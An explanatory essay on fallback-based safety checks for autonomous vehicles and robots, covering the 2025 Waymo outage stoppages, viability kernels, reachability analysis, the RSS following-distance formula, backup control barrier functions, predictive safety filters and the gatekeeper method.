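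Here the safe set was wrong. The fallback stopped the cars, but in places that were acceptable only while remote staff answered quickly. The power cut removed that support just when hundreds of cars needed it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which remote help relies on.

There was also a prediction error, but it concerned the fleet rather than any single car. One car waiting two minutes at a junction does little harm, but when many wait at once, the queue for help grows and the cars block buses, ambulances and one another. Checking each car separately cannot detect this, because the relevant state includes the other cars and the length of the queue. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This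 fits the evidence, since a company can see the whole queue and suspend its service. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the stoppages support the minimum standard he had proposed four years earlier. He writes that if a car waiting for help pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, level 3 is arguably the right classification.

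Waymo then gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars need to stop and ask less often as a result, but the middle of a junction is still a bad place to wait. In November 2026 several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco when they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

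### Building safe states in advance

Safe sets need not be rare, because people can build them and have long done so. A hard shoulder gives a failing car somewhere to stop outside the traffic. Aviation rules require twin-engined airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it on one engine within a set time. Some newer reactors have passive cooling, which uses gravity and evaporation instead of pumps. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operator action or outside power.

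The check during operation can be simple because other people have already worked out how wide a road's shoulder should be, how far an aircraft can fly on one engine, and how much water a reactor needs. A car's computer then has to find a path to the shoulder, and a flight crew has to compare the fuel on board with the distance to a listed runway.

Much of the foresight has therefore moved from run time to design time. This is often worthwhile because designers can take years, other people can check their work, and millions of trips can reuse the result. But designers have to consider every situation the system may meet over decades, while a check at run time has to cover only the current one. If they leave out a disturbance, every later check has the same gap. Fukushima's emergency cooling failed even though engineers had planned it in advance.

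The mathematical version divides the work in the same way. Gacsi and colleagues studied a car braking with its left and right wheels on surfaces of different grip, such as ice on one side. Braking as hard as possible on both sides can spin the car, while braking equally gently on both sides makes the stop much longer. Their method constructs in advance a small set of sideways motions and a brake controller that keeps the car within that set. While the car is moving, the computer predicts only whether that controller could bring the car back into the set within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the driver turns the wheel slowly, so it doesn't cover a sudden swerve.

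Safe states that people build need upkeep, and people can remove them. England turned the hard shoulder of some motorways into an ordinary traffic lane, with emergency bays at intervals. A fallback that relies on a continuous shoulder would fail there, even if the car and its software hadn't changed. The AP1000 reactor's passive cooling lasts 72 hours, after which someone has to refill its water tank or restore another way to cool the reactor.

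For driverless taxis, this kind of preparation includes places to pull over, backup communications and enough remote staff for when many cars need help at once. The SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with city agencies. How well Waymo's cars can rely on stopping and asking for help depends partly on how many people are available to answer. The SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

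## Which questions are cheap to answer and which are not

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and a lorry has stopped 60 metres ahead. We could ask whether braking will stop the car in time, whether any action will prevent a crash, or what the car should do to get its passengers home soonest. The claim that a fallback check needs little foresight applies only to the first question. The second can be as hard to answer as the third.

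If a computer has an exact model of how the car responds and nothing happens by chance, it can answer the braking question with one simulated run. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop, so the answer is no. Kim and colleagues timed a check of this kind, which simulates a single switch to the fallback. The check averaged 1.3 milliseconds for a robot with four state variables and 2.6 milliseconds for a car model with eight.

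Swerving might still work. If the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it moves 2 metres to the side in one second and another 2 metres in the next, while it straightens up. By then it has covered the 60 metres and is level with the lorry, one lane over. If the next lane is empty, this one manoeuvre is enough to show that the car can avoid the lorry. If swerving had failed too, somebody would have had to rule out every other combination of steering, braking and accelerating before answering no.

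To find the quickest way home, a planner has to compare how long each option would take, and that may depend on what happens long after the car has passed the lorry.

### The viability kernel

The viability kernel contains every state from which some course of action keeps the system acceptable forever. The car 60 metres from the lorry is in the kernel if the next lane is empty. States outside the kernel include those in which the system hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. Engineers call these inevitable collision states (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*).

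A computer can find the kernel by elimination. Suppose a road is divided into squares and ends at a wall. A car at speed 4 moves four squares per step, and it can change its speed by one before each step. The computer starts with every state in which the car hasn't hit the wall. It then repeatedly deletes each state from which every action leads to a crash or to a state already deleted. At speed 4, the first sweep deletes the states with fewer than 3 free squares, because the car would hit the wall even after slowing to speed 3. The second sweep deletes those with 3 or 4 free squares, and the third deletes those with 5. Later sweeps delete nothing at this speed, so a car at speed 4 needs at least 6 free squares.

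In symbols, with $S$ as the set of acceptable states and $f$ and $W$ as before, each sweep turns the set $K_n$ into

$$K_{n+1}=\{\,x\in K_n : \text{for some action } u,\ f(x,u,w)\in K_n \text{ for every } w\in W\,\}, \qquad K_0=S$$

On a finite grid the sweeps eventually stop deleting anything, and whatever is left is the kernel.

Simulating the fallback gives the same answer for this car. Braking from speed 4 takes it through 3, 2 and then 1 more squares, so finding the stopping distance takes two additions. Elimination has to go through every distance, speed and action several times, but it covers every manoeuvre and every starting state at once.

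The standard method for continuous motion is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. It stores a number at each point of a grid of states, initially the distance to the nearest obstacle. Working backwards in time, the computer lowers each number to the closest the system would come to an obstacle even with the best manoeuvre. A state is safe if its final number is positive. The numbers can also be used for steering, because the best evasive action is the one that makes them rise fastest or fall most slowly.

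The trouble is the size of the grid. With 100 points for each state variable, every extra variable makes the grid 100 times larger.

| System | State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a wall | 2 | $10^4$ |
| Robot moving in a plane | 4 | $10^8$ |
| Car with realistic steering and tyres | 8 | $10^{16}$ |
| One simulated F-16 | 16 | $10^{32}$ |
| Fifteen simulated F-16s | 240 | $10^{480}$ |

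According to Derajić, the practical limit is five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. The answer also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot discovering its surroundings as it moves would, strictly speaking, have to recompute it after every new observation. By contrast, simulating one flight of 15 aircraft takes roughly 15 times as much work as simulating one aircraft, so Black-Box Simplex could handle a system with 240 variables.

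Bansal and colleagues describe a method that reduces the computation by splitting some systems into smaller parts and combining the results, with no loss of accuracy in suitable cases. It worked on a ten-variable model of a four-rotor drone. Derajić trained neural networks to approximate the answer for systems with up to 13 variables. These networks are fast, but their answers aren't guaranteed to be correct, and a small error near the boundary can make an unsafe state look safe. To limit these errors, the network estimates only a safety margin, which the program subtracts from the measured distance to the obstacle. The margin can never be negative, so a point inside a known obstacle can't be classified as safe. The network can still underestimate how much room the robot needs to brake.

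Testing only one fallback can lead to needless overrides, as at the level crossing. Kim and colleagues computed the kernel for a robot, described by four variables, moving past a disc-shaped obstacle. They compared the kernel with the states in which safety filters did not intervene. The robot's task was to follow a line on one side of the disc, but its fallback was to drive to a line on the other side. Filters that tested an early switch to this fallback intervened in many states where the robot could safely have carried on and switched later.

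Committing to one fallback in advance greatly reduces the computation needed to check safety, because the check only has to predict what the system will do under that fallback instead of searching through all its possible behavior. Leaving the task out of a question isn't enough to make it easy to answer. The viability kernel, for example, concerns only safety but still takes a lot of computation.

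### How many plans a planner has to compare

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered two brute-force ways to plan a drive. One lists every possible sequence of $T$ actions. There are $100^T$ of these, or $10^{200}$ for the next ten seconds.

The other approach is to build a table with the long-term value of each action in each state, and look up the best action while driving. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the table is enormous. A nearby car has six variables: its position, speed and acceleration, both along the road and across it. With a crude ten values for each, one car has $10^6$ possible states and $k$ cars have $10^{6k}$, so three cars already have $10^{18}$. The viability kernel takes so much computation for the same reason, since its table also covers every combination of the variables' values.

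Theory gives little hope of a fast planning method that works in every case. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that finding a plan in a compactly described world without chance is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves every case quickly. If actions have random effects, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases provably take exponential time.

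But real planners don't enumerate every possibility. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planning programs succeed despite these results, and cites the explanation that they exploit the structure of their domains.

Mobileye's short list of manoeuvres, for example, combines goals such as "be in the middle of lane 2" or "follow that car two seconds behind". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count 16 goals for position across the road, 60 for position or speed along it, five ways to time the two together, and three degrees of aggressiveness. Multiplying these gives 14,400 options, which they round to $10^4$. A formula gives the accelerations for each option.

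If the planner simulates each option for ten seconds and the check simulates one emergency stop of five and a half seconds, the planner needs nearly 20,000 times as much computation as the check, which is far below a ratio of $10^{200}$ to one.

Even that may overstate the check's advantage. Evaluating one manoeuvre at a time can miss a good plan. A driver stuck behind a slow truck shortly before an exit might do best to overtake and then move back, but overtaking looks bad if the planner doesn't consider the second step. Examining every pair of manoeuvres would take $10^8$ runs, so the paper suggests learning from data how promising each option is. With enough training, a neural network can pick an action without any search while the car is moving. The fallback check may then take more computing time than the task policy, since it still has to simulate the whole stop. The check would still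 have the advantage that its simulation can establish that the stop is safe, whereas nobody may know whether the network's choice was good.

### Deriving the safe following distance

The minimum-gap formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, covers everything the driver in front might do. Its derivation shows why the check takes so little computation.

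The worst thing the front car can do is brake as hard as the model allows, at $b_{\max}$. If it brakes more gently, it will be further ahead at every later moment, which only helps. So checking that one case covers every way the driver might brake.

Now suppose that the rear car does as badly as the rules permit. During its response time $\rho$ it accelerates at $a$, so it covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. A car that brakes steadily from speed $v$ at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, so the rear car's total is

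$$D_r = v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}$$

The front car covers $D_f=v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ before it stops. If the gap starts at $d$, it is $d+D_f-D_r$ when both cars have stopped. This has to be positive, so $d$ must be greater than $D_r-D_f$.

That isn't quite a proof, because the formula covers only the end and the cars could conceivably collide before then. But the gap grows as long as the front car is faster. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car loses speed more quickly than the rear car, so the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The cars aren't touching at the start, so we only need to check the end.

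In the earlier example, the rear car covers 95.3 metres and the front car 56.3, which gives the gap of 39 metres.

When there are many cars nearby, the program repeats a calculation like this for each of them. Each result limits how fast the car it controls may accelerate, and the program applies the strictest limit. The work grows in proportion to $k$, the number of nearby cars, instead of $10^{6k}$.

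This works only because the rules never require opposite actions. If a rule also required drivers to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a driver caught between that car and one braking ahead would have to brake and accelerate at once. To resolve such conflicts, the program would have to consider all the cars together, which would take far more computation.

### What makes the check more expensive

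A fixed fallback can still be hard to check if it takes a long time to run. Saribatur and Eiter (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, studied a robot that searches for a missing person by always moving to the farthest point it can see. This simple rule works in some rooms, but in others the robot goes back and forth between two corners forever.

They prove that checking whether such a policy always reaches its goal is in PSPACE, and they report matching lower bounds for realistic cases. In the worst case, checking a policy can be as hard as finding a plan in a world without chance, because a run can be extremely long. A world with only 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and a policy might pass through most of them before it reaches the goal or returns to a state it has already visited. A time limit on the fallback avoids this, because the check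 can reject any run that takes too long.

**Disturbances.** If the brakes might deliver anything from 5 to 7 metres per second squared, a car at 30 metres per second stops in 64 to 90 metres, and the computer only needs to check the 90-metre stop. Often no single value is the worst case, so the computer has to track a set of possible positions, which spreads over time. If a steady side force that isn't in the model accelerates a vehicle sideways at 0.1 metres per second squared, the vehicle is 1.5 metres off course after an emergency stop of five and a half seconds, but would be 180 metres off after a minute. A fallback that steers back on course limits the drift, but the check then has to predict the steering as well.

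Chance makes an exact answer much harder. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether a given sequence of actions succeeds often enough is PP-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as counting the good outcomes among a vast number of random ones. Deciding whether any good enough sequence exists is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete, which adds a search for the sequence to the counting. Finding a sequence therefore still looks harder than checking one, but checking now takes more than a single run.

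Random sampling takes less computation to estimate the odds, but it is bad at finding rare accidents, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance, there is about a 37% chance that a million simulated runs will all miss it. Three million runs reduce that to 5%. At 1.3 milliseconds each, they would take over an hour, but the car needs its next command in a tenth of a second.

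If another driver or pilot could do anything, the check has to find the most dangerous response. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player tries to keep the system safe and the other tries to make it fail. The opponent can react instantly to whatever the controller does. Wind doesn't react, but the game also covers the worst gust that could occur.

A fixed fallback simplifies the game because only the opponent still has choices to make, but there can be many of them. An opponent with 100 actions at each of 30 steps has $10^{60}$ possible sequences, so searching them one by one would be as hopeless as brute-force planning. The single-lane check avoids this search because hard braking is obviously the worst case. At a busy junction, the worst case is often much less obvious.

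When sensors can't see the full state, the fallback has to work in every state that fits what they do see. The corresponding planning problem is to find a plan that works without any observations. According to *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018), this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially.

Drivers face a milder version of this problem at a blind corner. Suppose a car is waiting to pull out, with 60 metres of the main road visible. An oncoming driver with a one-second reaction time and brakes of 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 48 mph, but not from 70 mph. If the check allows for hidden cars at any speed, the car can never pull out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore limit the check to hidden cars travelling at up to some reasonable speed.

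The model includes a similar assumption about what lies beyond the car in front, which may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stopped vehicle. To stop in time from 30 metres per second, even a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared would have to stay 45 metres back, farther than is usual on a motorway. The model therefore lets the car assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. With this assumption, the check requires little computation and traffic keeps moving, but if the assumption is wrong, there may be a crash for which no one is clearly responsible under the model.

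### Good on average and safe every time

A planner can ignore unlikely events without losing much. Suppose a shortcut saves a minute on 999 trips out of 1,000 and adds an hour to the other one. It saves about 56 seconds a trip on average, so a planner should take it. If the rare outcome is a fatal crash, and the check counts that crash as possible, the check has to reject the shortcut no matter how much time it saves.

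The planner can also correct itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that they can't model everything other drivers will do in response to their car, so they plan again every tenth of a second, and a wrong guess about another driver's lane change matters only briefly. For comfort, they also accept a sensing error if the resulting action is nearly as good as the best one. Replanning doesn't fix a bad safety check in the same way. If the check wrongly lets a car get within 60 metres of an obstacle when it needs 75 to stop, a correct answer a tenth of a second later comes too late.

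A planner compares many options but needs only a rough estimate of each, while a fallback check examines one option and has to cover every case it allows for. The check takes less work if there are few cases or one is obviously the worst. If there are many cases that interact in complicated ways, covering them all can take more work than planning for a good average outcome.

Derajić describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a dense crowd finds no safe way forward because it allows for every movement the people around it might make. Engineers can add assumptions about how people behave until the robot moves again, but its safety then depends on those assumptions being true.

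### When the way back is harder than the task

In most of these examples the fallback is shorter than the task, but sometimes it is longer. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with an obstacle that swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide from it in a side pocket. They gave the retreat to the pocket a horizon of 12 seconds, while none of their filters predicted the task more than 10 seconds ahead.

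The airliner over an ocean is a more extreme case. The crew might be deciding whether to climb out of turbulence, which mainly affects the next few minutes, while checking for a fallback requires looking hours ahead. Late in the crossing, the nearest suitable airport may be the destination, so the fallback is to finish the flight.

The check can be easy even when the way back is long. Cave divers traditionally turn round once they have used a third of their gas, which leaves a third for the way out and a third in reserve. The way out gets longer as they swim in, but they still only have to read a gauge. This works because they leave by the same passage and already know how much gas it takes to swim it.

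When every action has an inverse, an agent can retrace any sequence of actions. If its starting point was safe and retracing is acceptable, it doesn't need to search for a way back. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives examples from standard planning problems, including a package delivery problem in which a lorry can always drive back and unload what it has loaded.

Actions that can't be undone are the hardest case. In 1935, scientists released cane toads in Queensland, Australia, to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. Releasing the toads was easy, but nobody has found a way to remove them.

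A strict fallback check could have stopped the toads' release with little analysis, since there was no known way to get them back. But it would also have stopped every other release of an insect or animal to control a pest, including the ones that worked. To approve the useful releases, somebody has to show that the results will remain acceptable indefinitely. That means predicting what the animals will eat, how fast they will breed and what will eat them, over decades, which takes far more foresight than releasing them. A trial in a sealed enclosure keeps a fallback available while it lasts, because the scientists can still kill the animals. The decision to release them afterwards still depends on predicting what they will do outside.

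## Backup plans in control engineering

Cars, drones and aircraft usually have a fallback that takes seconds, such as braking, hovering or pulling up. Engineers can build a safety filter around it in several ways. The simplest filter simulates the fallback and then accepts or rejects the task policy's command. Other filters adjust the command slightly, search for a new fallback at every step, or find the latest moment at which the fallback would still work. These designs differ in how often they interrupt the task and how much computation they need.

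### Backup control barrier functions

A backup control barrier function replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number, the safety margin, and limits how fast the margin may fall. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) develops the method step by step.

Checking for a backup plan starts with a constraint, written as a function $h$ for which $h(x)\ge 0$ exactly when the state $x$ is acceptable. For a car approaching an obstacle, $h$ can be the remaining distance $d$. Limiting how fast $d$ may shrink doesn't work on its own, because $d$ shrinks at the car's speed $v$ whatever the driver does with the pedals at that instant, so the limit doesn't restrict the command. A car touching the obstacle at 30 metres per second also satisfies $d\ge 0$, even though braking can no longer prevent the collision.

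The method therefore brings in the fallback policy $k_b$. Let $\varphi_\tau(x)$ be the state that the system would reach after following the fallback for $\tau$ seconds from $x$, which the computer finds by simulation. After $T_B$ seconds this path has to end in a small safe set, such as standing still. A second function, $h_b$, is zero or more inside that set. The margin is then

$$H(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T_B} h(\varphi_\tau(x)),\; h_b(\varphi_{T_B}(x))\Big\}$$

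The first term is the smallest margin along the simulated path, and the second tests whether the path ends in the small safe set. If $H(x)\ge 0$, the state is recoverable. The recoverable states form a larger set that contains the small one. This larger set doesn't need an explicit description, because one simulation determines whether a given state belongs to it. The system can also stay in the larger set forever. The fallback leads from any state in it to the small set, passing only through recoverable states.

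For the braking car, $H=d-v^2/(2b)$, where $b$ is its braking rate. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, is 80 metres from the obstacle, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, $H$ is 5 metres, the same spare distance as in the earlier example.

The last step chooses the command. Let $u_{\text{task}}$ be the task policy's command, $U$ the commands that the machine can carry out, and $F(x,u)$ the rate at which the state changes under command $u$. The filter solves

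$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\|u-u_{\text{task}}\|^2$$

subject to, for every $\tau$ from 0 to $T_B$,

$$\nabla h(\varphi_\tau(x))\,Q_\tau\,\big[F(x,u)-F(x,k_b(x))\big]+\alpha\big(h(\varphi_\tau(x))\big)\ge 0$$

The first line selects the permitted command closest to the task policy's command. In the second line, the bracket is the difference between the system's motion under $u$ and under the fallback. The matrix $Q_\tau$ converts that difference into its effect on the simulated path $\tau$ seconds later, and the gradient $\nabla h$ converts that effect into a gain or loss of margin. The function $\alpha$ limits how quickly the system can lose margin. This limit is zero when no margin is left and rises as the margin grows. A similar constraint keeps the end of the path in the safe set. In practice, the computer enforces the constraints at a finite number of points along the path.

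A recoverable state always has at least one permitted command, the fallback's own, because setting $u=k_b(x)$ makes the bracket zero and $\alpha$ is never negative there. The constraint at the end of the path needs an extra assumption about $\alpha$. By contrast, many simpler barrier methods can reach a state where no command within the machine's limits satisfies the constraint.

If $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, the rule for the braking car comes down to a limit on its acceleration:

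$$u\le b\left(\frac{\gamma H}{v}-1\right)$$

With 5 metres to spare at 30 metres per second, $\gamma=1$ per second requires the car to brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder, while $\gamma=10$ still lets it accelerate at 4. A car holding its speed would have to start slowing 105 metres from the obstacle with $\gamma=1$ and 78 metres from it with $\gamma=10$. Both values require full braking when the margin reaches zero. A small $\gamma$ gives smooth, early corrections, while a large one makes them later and more abrupt.

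Chen and colleagues timed the method on a car model with three state variables. Simulating the fallback took 1.4 milliseconds and choosing the command took 3.6. For a drone with 16 variables, the two steps took about 5 and 28 milliseconds. Choosing takes longer than simulating because every point on the path adds a constraint. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability needed 37 seconds of advance computation for the car and could not handle the drone.

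### Searching for a fallback at each step

A fixed fallback can miss an easy way out, such as swerving into an empty lane when the rule is to brake. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, searches for a way out instead. At every step it looks for a plan of $N$ commands that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_{\text{task}}-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x,\;\; x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in S,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in S_b$$

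Here $f$ predicts the next state, $S$ contains the acceptable states and $S_b$ is the safe set, as before. Only the plan's first command is compared with the task policy's. The rest of the plan just has to reach the safe set without breaking a constraint. If such a plan can begin with the task policy's command, the machine carries out that command unchanged. Otherwise it carries out the closest command that can begin such a plan.

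If the filter finds no plan of $N$ steps, it looks for one of $N-1$ steps. If the model is exact, such a plan must exist, because the unused part of the previous plan qualifies. After $N$ failures in a row, the machine has reached the safe set, and a simple controller takes over. Black-Box Simplex uses the same induction, but here the filter computes the plans itself.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a learning program that had to swing a simulated pendulum upright. Hanging straight down is 0 degrees and upright is 180, and the pendulum was not allowed past 185, so it could overshoot by only 5 degrees. The safe set was a region near the bottom where the motor could switch off. The program tried crude full-force commands and started with little data. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts, totaling 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. Without the filter,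 the same program broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

Wabersich and Zeilinger make a version of the claim examined here. They argue that finding a safety filter is "in general less complex" than finding the best policy, because the filter doesn't have to control the system well. They offer this as motivation and don't prove it. In the pendulum example, the filter computed only 20 steps ahead (about a second), while a whole attempt took 70. But it had to choose all 20 commands together, which is the kind of optimisation that planners do, so searching for a fallback saves less computation than fixing one in advance.

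### gatekeeper

*Gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) falls between these two designs. It keeps the fallback fixed and searches only for the time to switch to it. The computer first simulates the full planned task path followed by the fallback. If this combined path passes the check, the machine commits to it. If not, the computer tries switching a little earlier each time, down to an immediate switch. If every attempt fails, the machine stays on the path it last committed to.

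A test of this approach used a simulated helicopter that had to map the edge of a wildfire by flying along it at 15 metres per second, 100 metres out. The fire started with a perimeter of 16 kilometres and kept growing. The helicopter got a new thermal image only every ten seconds, and its only information about how fast the fire could spread was an upper limit of 8 kilometres an hour. Its fallback was to fly directly away from the fire. No fixed place was safe indefinitely, so the safe set moved. It consisted of states in which the helicopter was far enough from the fire and flying outwards fast enough to stay ahead of it.

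Without a filter, the planner flew the helicopter into the fire three times in a 50-minute flight, once by 32 metres. FASTER, a rival method, kept the helicopter out of the flames but let the fire surround it, because FASTER's plans covered a limited time and did not have to end anywhere safe. With an older backup filter, which blends the fallback's command into the task policy's, the helicopter stayed safe but averaged 240 metres from the fire and only 10 metres per second. With gatekeeper, it averaged 108 metres from the fire and 14.9 metres per second, and never came closer than 49 metres. Each gatekeeper search tried up to ten switching times and typically took 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 27 for the planner.

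In this case, the check took about an eighth as much computation as planning because it had few alternatives to compare. This was true even though it simulated further ahead. The planner's horizon was 120 seconds, while the check simulated up to 120 seconds of task path plus 120 seconds of fallback.

Agrawal and Panagou later worked out how much performance the method can lose. The committed path is identical to the task path until the switch, so it loses no performance before then. The total loss is therefore at most the penalty for deviating from the task path between the switch and the end of the planned period, which the computer can calculate while the machine is running. If this limit is small, a better fallback or a full search could improve the plan only slightly.

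The test of gatekeeper simulated a formation of three aircraft that had to avoid 24 zones covered by enemy weapons and could not slow below 80% of full speed. The followers' fallback was to join the leader's safe path, which a planner had already computed in about 13 seconds. Filtering the whole flight with gatekeeper took 3.6 seconds, while optimising complete trajectories took 303 seconds and still led the aircraft into some of the zones. A barrier method without a backup policy took 9.5 seconds and also failed. The test didn't check for collisions between the aircraft.

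### Comparing three filters

In 2026, Kim and colleagues described backup barrier functions, gatekeeper and model predictive shielding in a single framework. Model predictive shielding, a method from reinforcement learning, tests a switch to the fallback after a single time step. The group includes Panagou, who helped design gatekeeper.

They found that gatekeeper lets the task policy run unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, because the switching times gatekeeper tests include the only one that shielding tests. The same is true wherever backup barrier functions let the policy run unchanged, except in some states on the boundary.

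Besides the robot passing a disc, they simulated two systems with moving obstacles. In one, the robot in the hallway with a side pocket had to reach a goal at the far end. In the other, a car drove along a clear lane of a five-lane road, and its fallback was to cross a lane with another vehicle in it to reach an empty lane. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Filter | Hallway: task policy in control | Hallway: reached goal | Hallway: time per check | Road: task policy in control | Road: time per check |
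|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, parallel search | 87.5% | yes | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot went to the pocket once, waited for the obstacle to pass, and then went to the goal. On the road, the first two filters made the car change lanes unnecessarily because they evaluated the lane change and not the car's own lane, which was clear.

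These interventions came partly from the choice of fallback. A car in a clear lane can brake, and with that fallback all three filters would probably not have intervened. The ranking also depends on how well the computer can predict the task. In the hallway, gatekeeper simulated the task and the retreat together for up to 22 seconds, which required predicting the obstacle's position for that long. That was possible with an obstacle moving through at a steady speed, but it would be much harder with people walking about. Model predictive shielding simulated only about 12 seconds ahead. Engineers can therefore reduce needless interventions by predicting further ahead, but a fallback check was supposed to reduce the need for such prediction.

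### What a poor fallback costs

Such a filter is conservative if it intervenes when the system could have continued safely. How conservative it is depends largely on the fallback, because a poor fallback reaches the safe set from fewer states.

Suppose a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, but its designers choose a fallback that brakes at only 3 for passenger comfort. The stopping distance from 30 metres per second doubles from 75 to 150 metres. On a road with 100 metres of visibility, the firm fallback permits about 77 mph and the gentle one only 55, even though the car and the road are the same.

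The gentle fallback also takes ten seconds instead of five, so the computer has to simulate a longer period. If it simulates only five seconds, it can't approve any speed above 15 metres per second (34 mph), because the car would still be moving when the simulation ended. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, a longer horizon can enlarge the set of recoverable states but never shrink it. A bad fallback therefore leads to more interventions and more computing.

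In one test of the effect of fallback quality, a car had to stay within 1.8 metres of the middle of its lane. The first fallback steered back to the middle while holding a set speed. Its recoverable set was clearly smaller than the largest possible one, computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A revised fallback steered harder and slowed to a stop, and its recoverable set was almost identical to the largest possible one. A simple rule for avoiding another aircraft was also nearly perfect. The rule was to turn as hard as possible in a direction that depended on which side the other aircraft was on. That test assumed that the other aircraft would hold its heading, because backup barrier functions work poorly against a hostile opponent.

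Kim and colleagues warn that an overly aggressive fallback can also shrink the recoverable set. One example is braking fully when the wheels on one side are on ice.

Searching over switching times makes up for some of a fallback's faults but requires more computation. In the hallway, where gatekeeper could switch at any tenth of a second in a 10-second period, a complete search took about 100 simulations instead of one. The simulations are independent, so the parallel version could run them together and match the speed of the single check. With a shorter period or wider gaps between switching times, gatekeeper runs fewer simulations and behaves more like model predictive shielding.

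### Allowing for disturbances

All of these filters rely on predictions, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. To keep the guarantee, designers usually leave a margin for error, which the system then cannot use.

In the pendulum test, the further ahead a planned state lay, the tighter its limits were. A limit $i$ steps ahead shrank by the fraction

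$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,i/2}}{1-\rho^{\,1/2}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the allowance for one step's error, and $\rho$ describes how much of an error is left after a step of correction. The researchers used $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, so errors faded slowly and the allowances accumulated. Ten steps ahead, the upper limit of 185 degrees had shrunk by a fifth, to about 149. At the end of the 20-step plan, the safe set reached only 19 degrees either side of the bottom instead of 30. With the same settings, a 58-step plan would have had no room left. A longer horizon gives the pendulum more time to get back, but the limits tighten with each further step.

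If a controller can correct errors quickly, the limits need to shrink much less. With $\rho=0.25$, they would never shrink by more than 4%, however long the plan. In both cases the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, because the model comes from data. The filter also has to keep its plans in regions where the data make the model accurate enough, which can rule out a safe way back through unfamiliar states. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies the approach to neural network models.

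The 2024 journal version of gatekeeper allows for disturbances and for errors in the machine's estimate of its position. If wind and sensor errors can put a drone up to $R$ metres from its planned path, the path has to stay at least $R$ metres from every obstacle. This margin keeps the drone safe, but Agrawal and colleagues found that it can also leave the drone stuck. If the drone has drifted towards an obstacle, a new path starting there may be less than $R$ metres from the obstacle. The check then rejects that path and every later one, and the drone keeps hovering safely where it is.

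Their remedy is to keep the safe set a further $r$ metres away, where $r$ is the largest error in the position estimate. For example, if $R$ is half a metre and $r$ is 20 centimetres, the drone may fly as close as 50 centimetres to a wall but must be at least 70 centimetres away to stop and wait. The extra 20 centimetres let it start moving again but don't make it any safer. The group also flew a real four-rotor drone through a space that it mapped as it went, with gatekeeper filtering a human pilot's commands.

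A margin for error doesn't help if the actual error exceeds it. In their 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore added a second optimisation problem for when the first has no solution. The second problem always has a solution because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Its commands steer the system back towards states where the ordinary filter works. The system is no longer guaranteed to stay within the acceptable states, but it has a way to recover when it leaves them.

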